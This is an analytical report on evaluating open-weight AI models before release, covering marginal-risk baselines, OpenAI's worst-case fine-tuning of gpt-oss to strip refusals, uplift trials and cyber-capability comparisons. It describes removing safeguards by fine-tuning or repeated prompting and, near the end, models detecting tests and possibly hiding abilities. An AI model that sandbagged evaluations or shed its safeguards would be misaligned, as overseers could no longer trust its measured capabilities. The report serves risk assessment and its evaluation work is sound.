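The closed model is the hardest of the three baselines to use properly. Its provider can block attackers from using its full abilities, so the fair comparison is between the open model without safeguards and the closed model with them. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that those safeguards work, since people can sometimes get around a closed model's refusals with prompts or remove them through hosted fine-tuning. The developer therefore has to estimate how often an attacker would get past the safeguards.

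*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified checks. This is an easy way to decide which models to examine first. Used alone, it could let through the model in the invented example, which is weaker than the best closed model but much more useful to an attacker whom the closed model refuses to help.

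Real results can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that laboratory biology requires. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model, and about the same as open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Compared with other models, it was unremarkable. But the best models on this test, open and closed, scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, far above what a beginner could do with a textbook. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

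Companies have not agreed on a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected the relevant clauses from company safety policies as of October 2025. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools "such as internet search". Microsoft explicitly included the open-weight models then available. Meta's critical threshold applied only if the harmful scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, that clause would exempt two models that each made the same attack possible, because neither would be necessary. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of such policies, found that developers did not consistently specify their baseline and recommended that they do so. It would be better still if they reported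 results against both web search and the strongest open-weight model, which would make it much harder to choose the baseline that makes a model look safer.

### How small increases add up

In the invented example, attacks succeeded 1% of the time before anyone published a capable model. Ten releases followed, from one or more developers, and each raised the rate by 0.2 percentage points, so it stood at 2.8% after the ninth.

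| Release | Success rate | Added since the last release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | – | – |
| First | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Second | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Third | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Fifth | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Sixth | 2.2% | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Tenth | 3.0% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

With 1,000 attempts a year, successful attacks rise from 10 to 30 over the ten releases. A rule that allowed each release to raise the success rate by up to half a percentage point over the strongest existing open-weight model would still have approved all ten. A rule based on relative increases would have become more lenient as the danger grew, since the first release raised the rate by 20% and the tenth by only about 7%.

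The example leaves out improvements in defence, which could have lowered the rate. Without them, the rate does not fall on its own, because published weights remain in circulation.

*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls this problem "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* applies it to open weights, arguing that a developer must not justify a release by comparing it with its own previous one. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, adds that a developer can pass any test of this kind by releasing models in smaller steps. In the example, a developer whose model adds 0.6 points could publish two weaker versions first, so that each of the three releases adds only 0.2 points.

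### Fixed dates, running totals and limits

One solution is to keep the baseline fixed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, before accounting for safeguards. If developers in the example had compared every model with the original 1% and allowed an increase of up to half a percentage point, the first two releases would have passed and the third would have failed.

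A fixed baseline also makes added risk easier to detect, because small increases between releases add up. An experimenter would need about 43,000 simulated attacks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1.0% to 1.2% at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would take fewer than 800. Trials with human participants are never as large as 43,000 attempts, so a developer that tests only against the last release will usually miss an increase as small as the first.

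The Frontier Model Forum objects that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a developer that holds to the 2023 standard is at a disadvantage if its rivals do not. In the example, if everyone else kept publishing, withholding the tenth model would prevent only the last 0.2 points, at least until somebody published another.

Another reply is to keep a running total of the increases from successive releases and stop releasing when it reaches an agreed limit. A limit of one point would be reached with the fifth release. Unlike a comparison with 2023, the total would not count changes that had nothing to do with AI models. But it depends on estimates of the individual steps, and increases too small to detect would each be recorded as zero. It also has to cover all developers, since ten companies keeping separate totals would each have recorded just 0.2 points. Tse and colleagues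 ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the threshold for release. That would help, but it doesn't settle who would keep the total for the whole industry.

An absolute limit caps the total risk from all sources. With a limit of 2%, the fifth release would be the last. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that companies or regulators must establish a stable level of tolerable risk before they can use marginal risk safely. An absolute limit is the most direct protection against accumulating risk, but also the hardest to apply. Williams and colleagues note that the total risk of catastrophe is hard to quantify because such events are rare and there is little evidence about them. A limit on its own also lets the first developers to release their models use up the whole allowance. Once the total risk exceeds the limit, even a release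 that adds no risk is forbidden.

The LessWrong post also mentions a cap on how fast risk may rise, which it says nobody has proposed. Such a cap would remove the advantage of taking smaller steps, but total risk could still reach any level eventually.

Combining two of these baselines is more workable than using any one alone. Comparison with a fixed date shows how much risk has grown since then, and comparison with today's strongest open-weight model shows how much of it one developer's decision can still change. Using both does not settle the dispute over whether a small increase over that model is enough to permit a release when the increase since the fixed date is large.

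### When rivals are about to publish

The baseline to subtract is the harm that would occur over the same period without the release, including harm from models that other developers have not published yet. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, publishing first only makes the harm happen sooner.

Suppose again that there are 1,000 attempts a year and that a release adds 0.2 percentage points to their success rate, or two successful attacks a year. If a rival will publish an equivalent model in three months, the release adds half an attack. If no rival publishes within the year, it adds two. A developer that thinks these outcomes equally likely gets an average of 1.25. The estimate can vary fourfold depending on what the developer assumes about its rivals' plans, even though the model and its test results are the same.

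The guess is sometimes a good one, as it was after Moonshot promised a date for releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. But most developers do not announce release dates, and outsiders cannot test unpublished weights. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

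Releasing a model may add risk even when a rival's model is equally capable. According to Williams and colleagues, the release adds no risk only if criminals know that the rival's model can help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They doubt that these conditions usually hold. A famous company's release, with good documentation and versions that run on ordinary computers, could reach people who would never have found an obscure equivalent.

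Predictions about rivals can also be partly self-fulfilling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how, within weeks of one developer releasing a model it had tested, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. The timing doesn't show that the first release caused the others, but when a developer waits for a rival to release first, its rivals may be waiting too.

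When several releases would each be enough to cause a harm, measuring marginal risk can miss the harm altogether. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who develops cancer after being exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, so each mine's marginal contribution is zero. Some courts would still hold every mine liable.

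Company policies differ on whether the baseline can include a rival system that is only expected. In the versions that Williams and colleagues examined, Anthropic could relax its safeguards if another developer was "on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI first had to "rigorously confirm" that a rival had developed or released such a system. For open weights, OpenAI's stricter condition is better, and it should also require that the rival's weights are already public, because a developer cannot reverse its own release if the expected competitor never appears.

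## Testing a model with its safeguards removed

OpenAI has a set of long written questions about the five stages of making a biological weapon. The larger of the two models whose weights it published in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, scored zero on them because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI then trained a private copy to comply and to do better at biology, and that this copy outscored human experts, who get about 20%. A determined attacker who downloaded the weights could make something like this copy.

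### Why a refusal rate says little

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. It measures an obstacle that every user of a closed model faces, even if some find a way round it. An attacker can train refusals out of an open-weight model, so its refusal rate describes only the version that the developer released. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier releases on these grounds, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, whose developers estimated potential harm by reporting refusals.

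The attacker may not have to do the fine-tuning. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports about 7,000 models on Hugging Face fine-tuned to lack safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers can at best make such fine-tuning laborious.

Refusal rates also miss skills that a model never refuses to use. gpt-oss-120b refused none of OpenAI's hacking tests, and the closed model o3 refused 0.7% of the time. A model can refuse every request on a list of obvious crimes and still break into a computer when the task looks like ordinary security work.

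Developers should still publish refusal rates, because most people run a model unmodified and companies that build products on it need to know how it behaves. But to decide whether to release the weights, developers need to estimate what a capable outsider could do with the model after altering it. In a worst-case test, the tester estimates this by removing the model's refusals, strengthening its dangerous skills, giving it useful tools and then measuring what it can do.

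Outsiders can test a model with its safeguards removed only if they have its weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends full-access audits because an auditor who can only send prompts and read answers cannot assess what happens when people modify the model. The institute's researchers rate these audits and the filtering of training data as two of the most important techniques for managing open-weight risk.

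### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on processor time. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. OpenAI simulated the attacker with the training system it uses for its own reasoning models.

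The study covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues left this out because gpt-oss was far from the danger level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

The researchers compared the strengthened model with o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. They did not fine-tune the other three open-weight models or give them the same tools. The comparison therefore probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead over them, which is safer than understating it when deciding whether to release.

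#### Biology

The main tests were four sets of questions. OpenAI charted the models' scores and had PhD scientists answer most of the questions, so readers could compare the models with experts.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Strengthened gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Explain the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, and not clearly different from the three rivals |
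| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on things specialists rarely write down | 63% for a strong expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores, and about level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished procedure that a scientist has used | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above the three rivals |

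The model did well on questions it could answer from text but badly at working out why an experiment had failed. Wallace and colleagues noticed this weakness early and built training data to correct it, yet the model still fell short of the experts. Its shortfall is more reassuring than a low score from a model nobody had tried to improve.

Two of OpenAI's documents report slightly different results on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put the strengthened model one point ahead of o3, whereas OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks o3 first. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss, and the card used the release version. A gap this small is within the noise, as some of the tests have margins of error several points wide.

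SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further sets of questions with OpenAI. On average, the strengthened model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and had people probe it by hand. OpenAI reports no scores for that work, but says the model was generally better than DeepSeek's and less reliable and thorough than o3.

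Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing its refusals and letting it browse the web. A volunteer group cannot spend a million dollars attacking its own model, but it may be able to afford those two steps. If gpt-oss is typical, they would reveal most of what a much more expensive attack would. But one model is weak evidence, and a group should not rely on the cheap test if the result is near a danger level.

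#### Cybersecurity

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition puzzles where the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. They trained the model on 264 of these and tested it on a separate, professional-level set, counting a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The training raised the score slightly, by less than the margin of error, and left it three percentage points below o3's.

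They also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Each model had to break in and exploit several weaknesses in sequence, as a real intruder would. Without hints, every model scored zero on all five. The paper suggests that hints led to some successes, but the model card records none even with hints.

The researchers then tried other ways to raise the hacking scores, such as training on another model's successful solutions or having the model pick the best of several possible next steps, but none added more than four points. They estimated, however, that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each.

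The model did not try to open the web browser in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came more from weak general competence than from a lack of hacking knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, abandoned promising approaches and guessed.

### What the outside reviewers changed

Before finishing the study, OpenAI showed a draft and details of the training data to SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent.

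Some of the changes affected the results. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. It added the training data on faulty procedures and a new test of the same skill using material that was not online. It also separated wrong answers from refusals, so readers could tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because it refused to answer.

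OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to score the model on the best of several attempts in every test, which OpenAI thought would gain little. Another was to stop counting ProtocolQA towards the danger threshold because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test measured quite the same thing. The third was to estimate what an attacker could do by combining models, asking a closed model the harmless questions and an open model the ones the closed model refused.

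METR (2025) says in its own account of the review that it made 17 of the recommendations, and it judged that OpenAI had carried out eight of them, including five of its six urgent ones. According to METR, OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account for approval. OpenAI had it remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

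METR also did not test gpt-oss. It read the draft, a description of the training data, and records of tests on o4-mini, a different OpenAI model that had gone through similar training. This was a useful check on the experiment's design but not a full-access audit. SecureBio came closer to one because its tests used the altered model.

### From the results to the release

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "High" level of capability for each danger. A model reaches High in biology if it can give beginners enough real help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology or cybersecurity, even after the extra training.

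OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. It decided that the release would not, because on most tests at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They leave the final judgement to what they call a holistic process, which also considered how attacks might happen and which safeguards were available.

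Outsiders cannot check the first conclusion, because OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High. METR asked for clear criteria twice. The second time, OpenAI answered that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. On tacit knowledge, for example, the model beat a strong individual expert but lost to the experts' combined answers, and a reader cannot tell which of these was supposed to be the threshold.

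METR also noted that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which measures laboratory troubleshooting and which one reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop. OpenAI's case that its models were below High in biology therefore depended heavily on troubleshooting.

Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter capability limits for open weights than for closed models, because monitoring and access controls can reduce some of the danger from closed models. OpenAI applied its usual High threshold to gpt-oss, so a model just below High would have passed that check whether or not OpenAI planned to publish the weights. OpenAI also gave extra weight to the comparison with existing models.

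### What has overtaken the comparisons

When OpenAI began its comparison, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open-weight rival to gpt-oss. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out before the work was finished. Both did well enough in biology that gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance, so it might have seemed riskier a few weeks earlier.

All three rival models are now old. Zhang reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from December 2025, outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests, and that Kimi K2.5, released a month later, led in searching and browsing the web. Newer open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, have since overtaken both. The August 2025 scores are therefore no longer a suitable baseline for a new release.

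o3 no longer marks a safe ceiling either. OpenAI had begun treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology before it released gpt-oss. The cybersecurity results have aged even more. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues could write that the best models were well below the skill of expert hackers. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites Anthropic's report from April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and written working attacks without human guidance. A developer can copy the design of the gpt-oss study, but it needs harder hacking tests and new comparison models.

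### The Inkling assessment

The AI company Thinking Machines published that essay in July 2026 to explain how it had decided to release the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It had asked whether the models would add "material incremental risk" beyond that of existing open-weight models. Because Inkling accepts images and audio as well as text and is easy to customise, the company also considered whether it might make a dangerous ability easier to use without making that ability stronger.

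Thinking Machines' own staff ran three groups of tests. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of other misuse, including cases where the model acted through software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio. These pairs could show whether a model recognised harm or merely reacted to alarming words. The company reports that both models were in line with other open-weight models in all three groups.

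Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. According to Thinking Machines, the testers who examined abilities found none that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that from existing open-weight models, and those who examined safeguards found them not meaningfully weaker than those models' safeguards.

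Finally, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines tested for more kinds of harm than OpenAI did, and it asked the right question about altered versions. But in its essay, the company described the results only in words, without scores or margins of error. It did not name the models that Inkling was in line with or say how large an increase would count as material, so readers have to take its word for the conclusions. OpenAI withheld its danger thresholds, but readers of its study can at least see which tests the strengthened model came close to passing.

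The two companies also simulated different attackers. Thinking Machines describes training its models to comply, which corresponds to the first half of OpenAI's procedure, but it does not describe training them to become better at biology or hacking. If Inkling resembles gpt-oss, the omission may not matter much for hacking, since additional training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. Training helped more in biology, so an attacker with specialist data might make the model more capable there than Thinking Machines did.

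### How few developers test this way

OpenAI and Thinking Machines are unusual in having tried to test a model with its safeguards removed. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly use methods that were designed for closed models and do not account for the particular risks of open weights. They propose four criteria for evaluating open-weight models in proportion to those risks. They also reviewed how 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 had been evaluated, and found that one family met all four criteria and most met none.

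The review weakens an argument that Thinking Machines and OpenAI both use, that a new model is acceptable because it resembles those already available. If hardly anyone has examined the existing models properly, a newcomer can learn little from their developers' evaluations about how dangerous the baseline is, and has to run the worst-case tests on the rival models too. OpenAI said it did not do this because it lacked the capacity, and few developers have more. The review does not show that the other 36 families are dangerous. Many may be too weak to pose a serious risk, and some developers may have run tests without publishing them.

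### The attacker behind the score

Every worst-case test is designed around a particular kind of user. Zhang's scheme describes that user by six attributes, and filling them in for the gpt-oss study shows what the study's scores mean. For contrast, the right-hand column describes a hypothetical beginner who does not train the model but downloads a copy that somebody else has altered.

| Attribute | Attacker whom OpenAI simulated | Beginner with an altered copy |
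|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Expert in training AI models | Can install and run a model |
| Subject knowledge | Enough to collect specialist data | School biology |
| Organisation | Not specified | Works alone |
| Infrastructure | Strong systems for training models | One rented processor |
| Money | At least $1 million for processor time | A few thousand dollars |
| Time | Not specified | Three months |

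OpenAI's High level in biology is about beginners, and the study is relevant to it even though no beginner has a million dollars' worth of processor time, because an expert could alter the model and a beginner could then use it. Tse and colleagues warn that one person's modified version can spread to a large number of users. The harm would then depend on how capable the expert's money and skill make the model, and on how much of that capability the beginner knows enough to use. OpenAI's question sets measured only the model's capability.

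The same test score can be alarming or mildly reassuring, depending on the attacker's time and infrastructure. One estimate is that gpt-oss could solve 75% of professional hacking challenges if given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts may be feasible for a patient, well-funded group searching published software for flaws on its own machines. Wallace and colleagues think it would probably deter somebody breaking into a live system, where each failure risks discovery.

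An attacker could also be stronger than the one in OpenAI's test. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes its version. The start-up would have more specialist data than OpenAI assumed, and anyone who downloaded its version would benefit from that training. OpenAI's definition of the attacker excluded this case, so its conclusion covers what a criminal could do with the released weights and a large budget, but not what other people's improvements might add over several years.

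Who is likely to misuse a model also depends on its size. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because of the hardware and expertise these models need. The developer of a small model should therefore worry more about the lone beginner than the developer of a huge one should. The beginner's column would be the wrong profile for a model as large as Muse Spark Open, unless a company rented out access to an altered copy.

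### How worst-case tests go wrong

Nearly every mistake in these tests makes the model look less dangerous than it is. A tester who doesn't find an ability may not have tried hard enough. Zhang quotes the machine learning researcher David Krueger telling Canada's parliament that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

The most common mistake is weak elicitation, which means failing to get the model's best performance. One sign is a report that gives a single score from a single attempt. A good report shows how the score changes with more attempts, computing time or training, because a score that is still rising when the test ends is not the model's maximum. METR asked OpenAI for such charts. One showed that the score did not rise when several copies of gpt-oss voted on each biology answer, which suggests that more voting would not have helped.

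Many developers publish too little about their testing for anyone to judge it. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what seven developers reported in July 2025 about the tools they gave their models and the number of attempts they allowed. Two gave specifics, two mentioned neither, and three reported no tests of dangerous capabilities.

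A test also underestimates the threat if it leaves out tools an attacker will connect to the model, such as a web browser, security software or other models. Records of failed attempts often show where this has happened. If the model knew what to do but ran out of time or could not read a tool's output, better software around it might have let it succeed. Many of gpt-oss's hacking failures were like this. Wallace and colleagues blamed the model's general competence, which is reasonable, but they also acknowledged that their software was simple and that more elaborate setups had improved results in other studies. The hacking scores are therefore less convincing as an upper limit than the biology scores.

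Some tests are too easy to be informative. OpenAI stopped reporting high-school hacking challenges because they were no longer useful for assessing risk, and it planned to drop its standard refusal test because its recent models all did so well on it. When every model scores near the top, a new one can be much more capable without scoring noticeably higher. The simulated networks were too hard. Every model scored zero on them without hints, so the test could not show how close gpt-oss came to succeeding or whether it was ahead of its rivals.

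A test can also leak. If the questions and answers are online, a model may have learned them in training or may look them up. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions, and for biology it had scientists write procedures that nobody could find online. A model that does far better on the public version of a test than on a private one has probably seen the answers. Leaked answers make the model look more dangerous, unless they have raised the baseline score too.

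Lastly, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on 15 models with between 270 million and 70 billion weights. The researchers gave each model pairs of prompts, one resembling ordinary use and the other hinting at a test, and checked whether they could tell from the model's internal activity which kind it had been given. The signal distinguishing the two kinds was stronger in larger models, and it grew with size regularly enough to forecast its strength in future models.

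A signal inside the model does not prove that the model acts on it, and the experiment did not show any model deliberately scoring low. Testers can check for this by giving the same task in two forms, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like ordinary work. A model that fails only the exam is hiding what it can do. Testers who have the weights can also search for the signal directly, as the researchers did, which is one more reason to give an outside auditor the weights and not just an account on the developer's servers.

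## Judging whether test results predict real harm

A developer learns from a worst-case test what its model can do for a skilled tester. A further question is whether criminals will do more damage once the weights are public. The table ranks four kinds of evidence about this, from least to most direct.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | The share of set tasks that the model completes | How the model's ability compares with that of other models or experts | Whether people can turn the ability into harm |
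| Expert red-teaming | What specialists can get the model to do | That a dangerous result is possible | How often an ordinary attacker would manage it |
| Controlled trials with people | How much better people do with the model than without it | The model's effect on those people | Rare outcomes, determined criminals and newer models |
| Incidents after release | Harm to actual victims | That the harm happened | Harm that nobody noticed or traced to the model |

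The four kinds of test differ in which results deserve trust. A low benchmark score is reassuring if the testers tried hard to get good answers, since a model that cannot explain a procedure is unlikely to help anyone carry it out. A high score is weaker evidence of real harm, because a criminal may be held up by something the benchmark leaves out. In red-teaming, a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because one success proves that the task can be done, while specialists may fail only because they ran out of time. Trials with people come closest to measuring uplift, but they are slow and expensive, and few have had enough participants to detect a small effect.

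Incidents are the only direct evidence of harm, but they come too late to inform the decision to release the model involved. Other developers can still learn from them how far to trust the tests, for example if a model that alarmed its testers did little damage, or one that seemed safe did a lot.

### What novices can do with a model in biology

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biological security. Some had language models and others had only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had scores from experts using the internet on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat those experts on three. The two experiments published in 2024 had found no significant advantage.

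Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices between June and August 2025. The novices attempted practical tasks that together represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models and the other only the internet.

| Result | With language models | Internet only | Chance of so large a gap if models had no effect |
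|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% | 76% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 6% |

The completion rates amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so they provide almost no evidence about whether models have a modest effect. By a standard calculation, groups of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if models raised completion from 6.6% to about 22%. The individual tasks are more informative. The group with models did better on four of the five, though no single difference was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would be a moderate hindrance, to 2.62.

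Models help novices a lot with answering questions but little with laboratory work, partly because laboratory work depends on skilled hands and on noticing that something has gone wrong. A novice who doesn't recognise a problem can't describe it to a chatbot. OpenAI's strengthened version of gpt-oss was also weak at diagnosing failed experiments. Another reason is that novices got less out of the models than they could have. In the desk study, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. That part of the gap may shrink as people get used to working with AI.

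These trials support only the conclusion that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. They don't rule out useful help for someone with some training, or for a group with a year to practise. The models are also more than a year old, and both trials compared them only with the internet, not with other open-weight models.

A small developer cannot run a trial with 153 people, but it can check whether its model diagnoses failed experiments better than the models of mid-2025 did. If the model is no better, the laboratory trial is reasonable evidence about it. If the model is much better, the developer should no longer cite that trial and should ask outside specialists what the improvement means.

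### The lag in hacking

For cybersecurity, the developer can get closer to the real activity without recruiting anyone, since a model can attack a simulated network by itself. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, used two types of test to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months the institute had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

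The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 require a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

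The upper figure comes from longer attacks on simulated company networks. The main attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled.

AISI gives the network results less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not stick to a long plan. This matters to a publisher because an attacker could make up for poor planning by supervising the model, but would find it harder to supply a missing skill. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that did well on them might still fail against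 a well-run company. Other features of the tests suggest that the risk could be greater than the results indicate. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, and it got past the few refusals it met by trying repeatedly.

Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. At the developers' advertised rates, a full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Somebody with $85 could run V4-Pro 71 times. Extra runs would not get a model past a step it can never solve, but for crimes that depend on the number of attempts, a cheap, slightly worse model may do more damage than an expensive, better one.

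AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Z.ai's next model soon made it possible to check whether they would.

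### What evaluators found in GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it warned that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It published the weights after a short delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately trained the model for this by letting it practise in controlled environments. On CyberGym, a benchmark that measures how well models find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.

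Barry put the same model six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests, although its score on the single benchmark would suggest that open-weight models had caught up. Training a model on one kind of task can raise its score there much faster than its ability elsewhere, so one benchmark is a poor basis for a decision, whether the result looks alarming or comforting.

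In an assessment published on 17 September, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic cited that finding in an analysis twelve days later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits without human help. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner has not allowed. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*, an article on the dispute, that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview.

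Those counts correspond to success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. If every attempt were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points, three times the difference. It would be wider if the models tried the same flaws repeatedly. The test therefore gives no good reason to think that either model is better at this task. It does show that a downloadable model had reached roughly the level at which Anthropic had decided, five months earlier, to restrict its own model.

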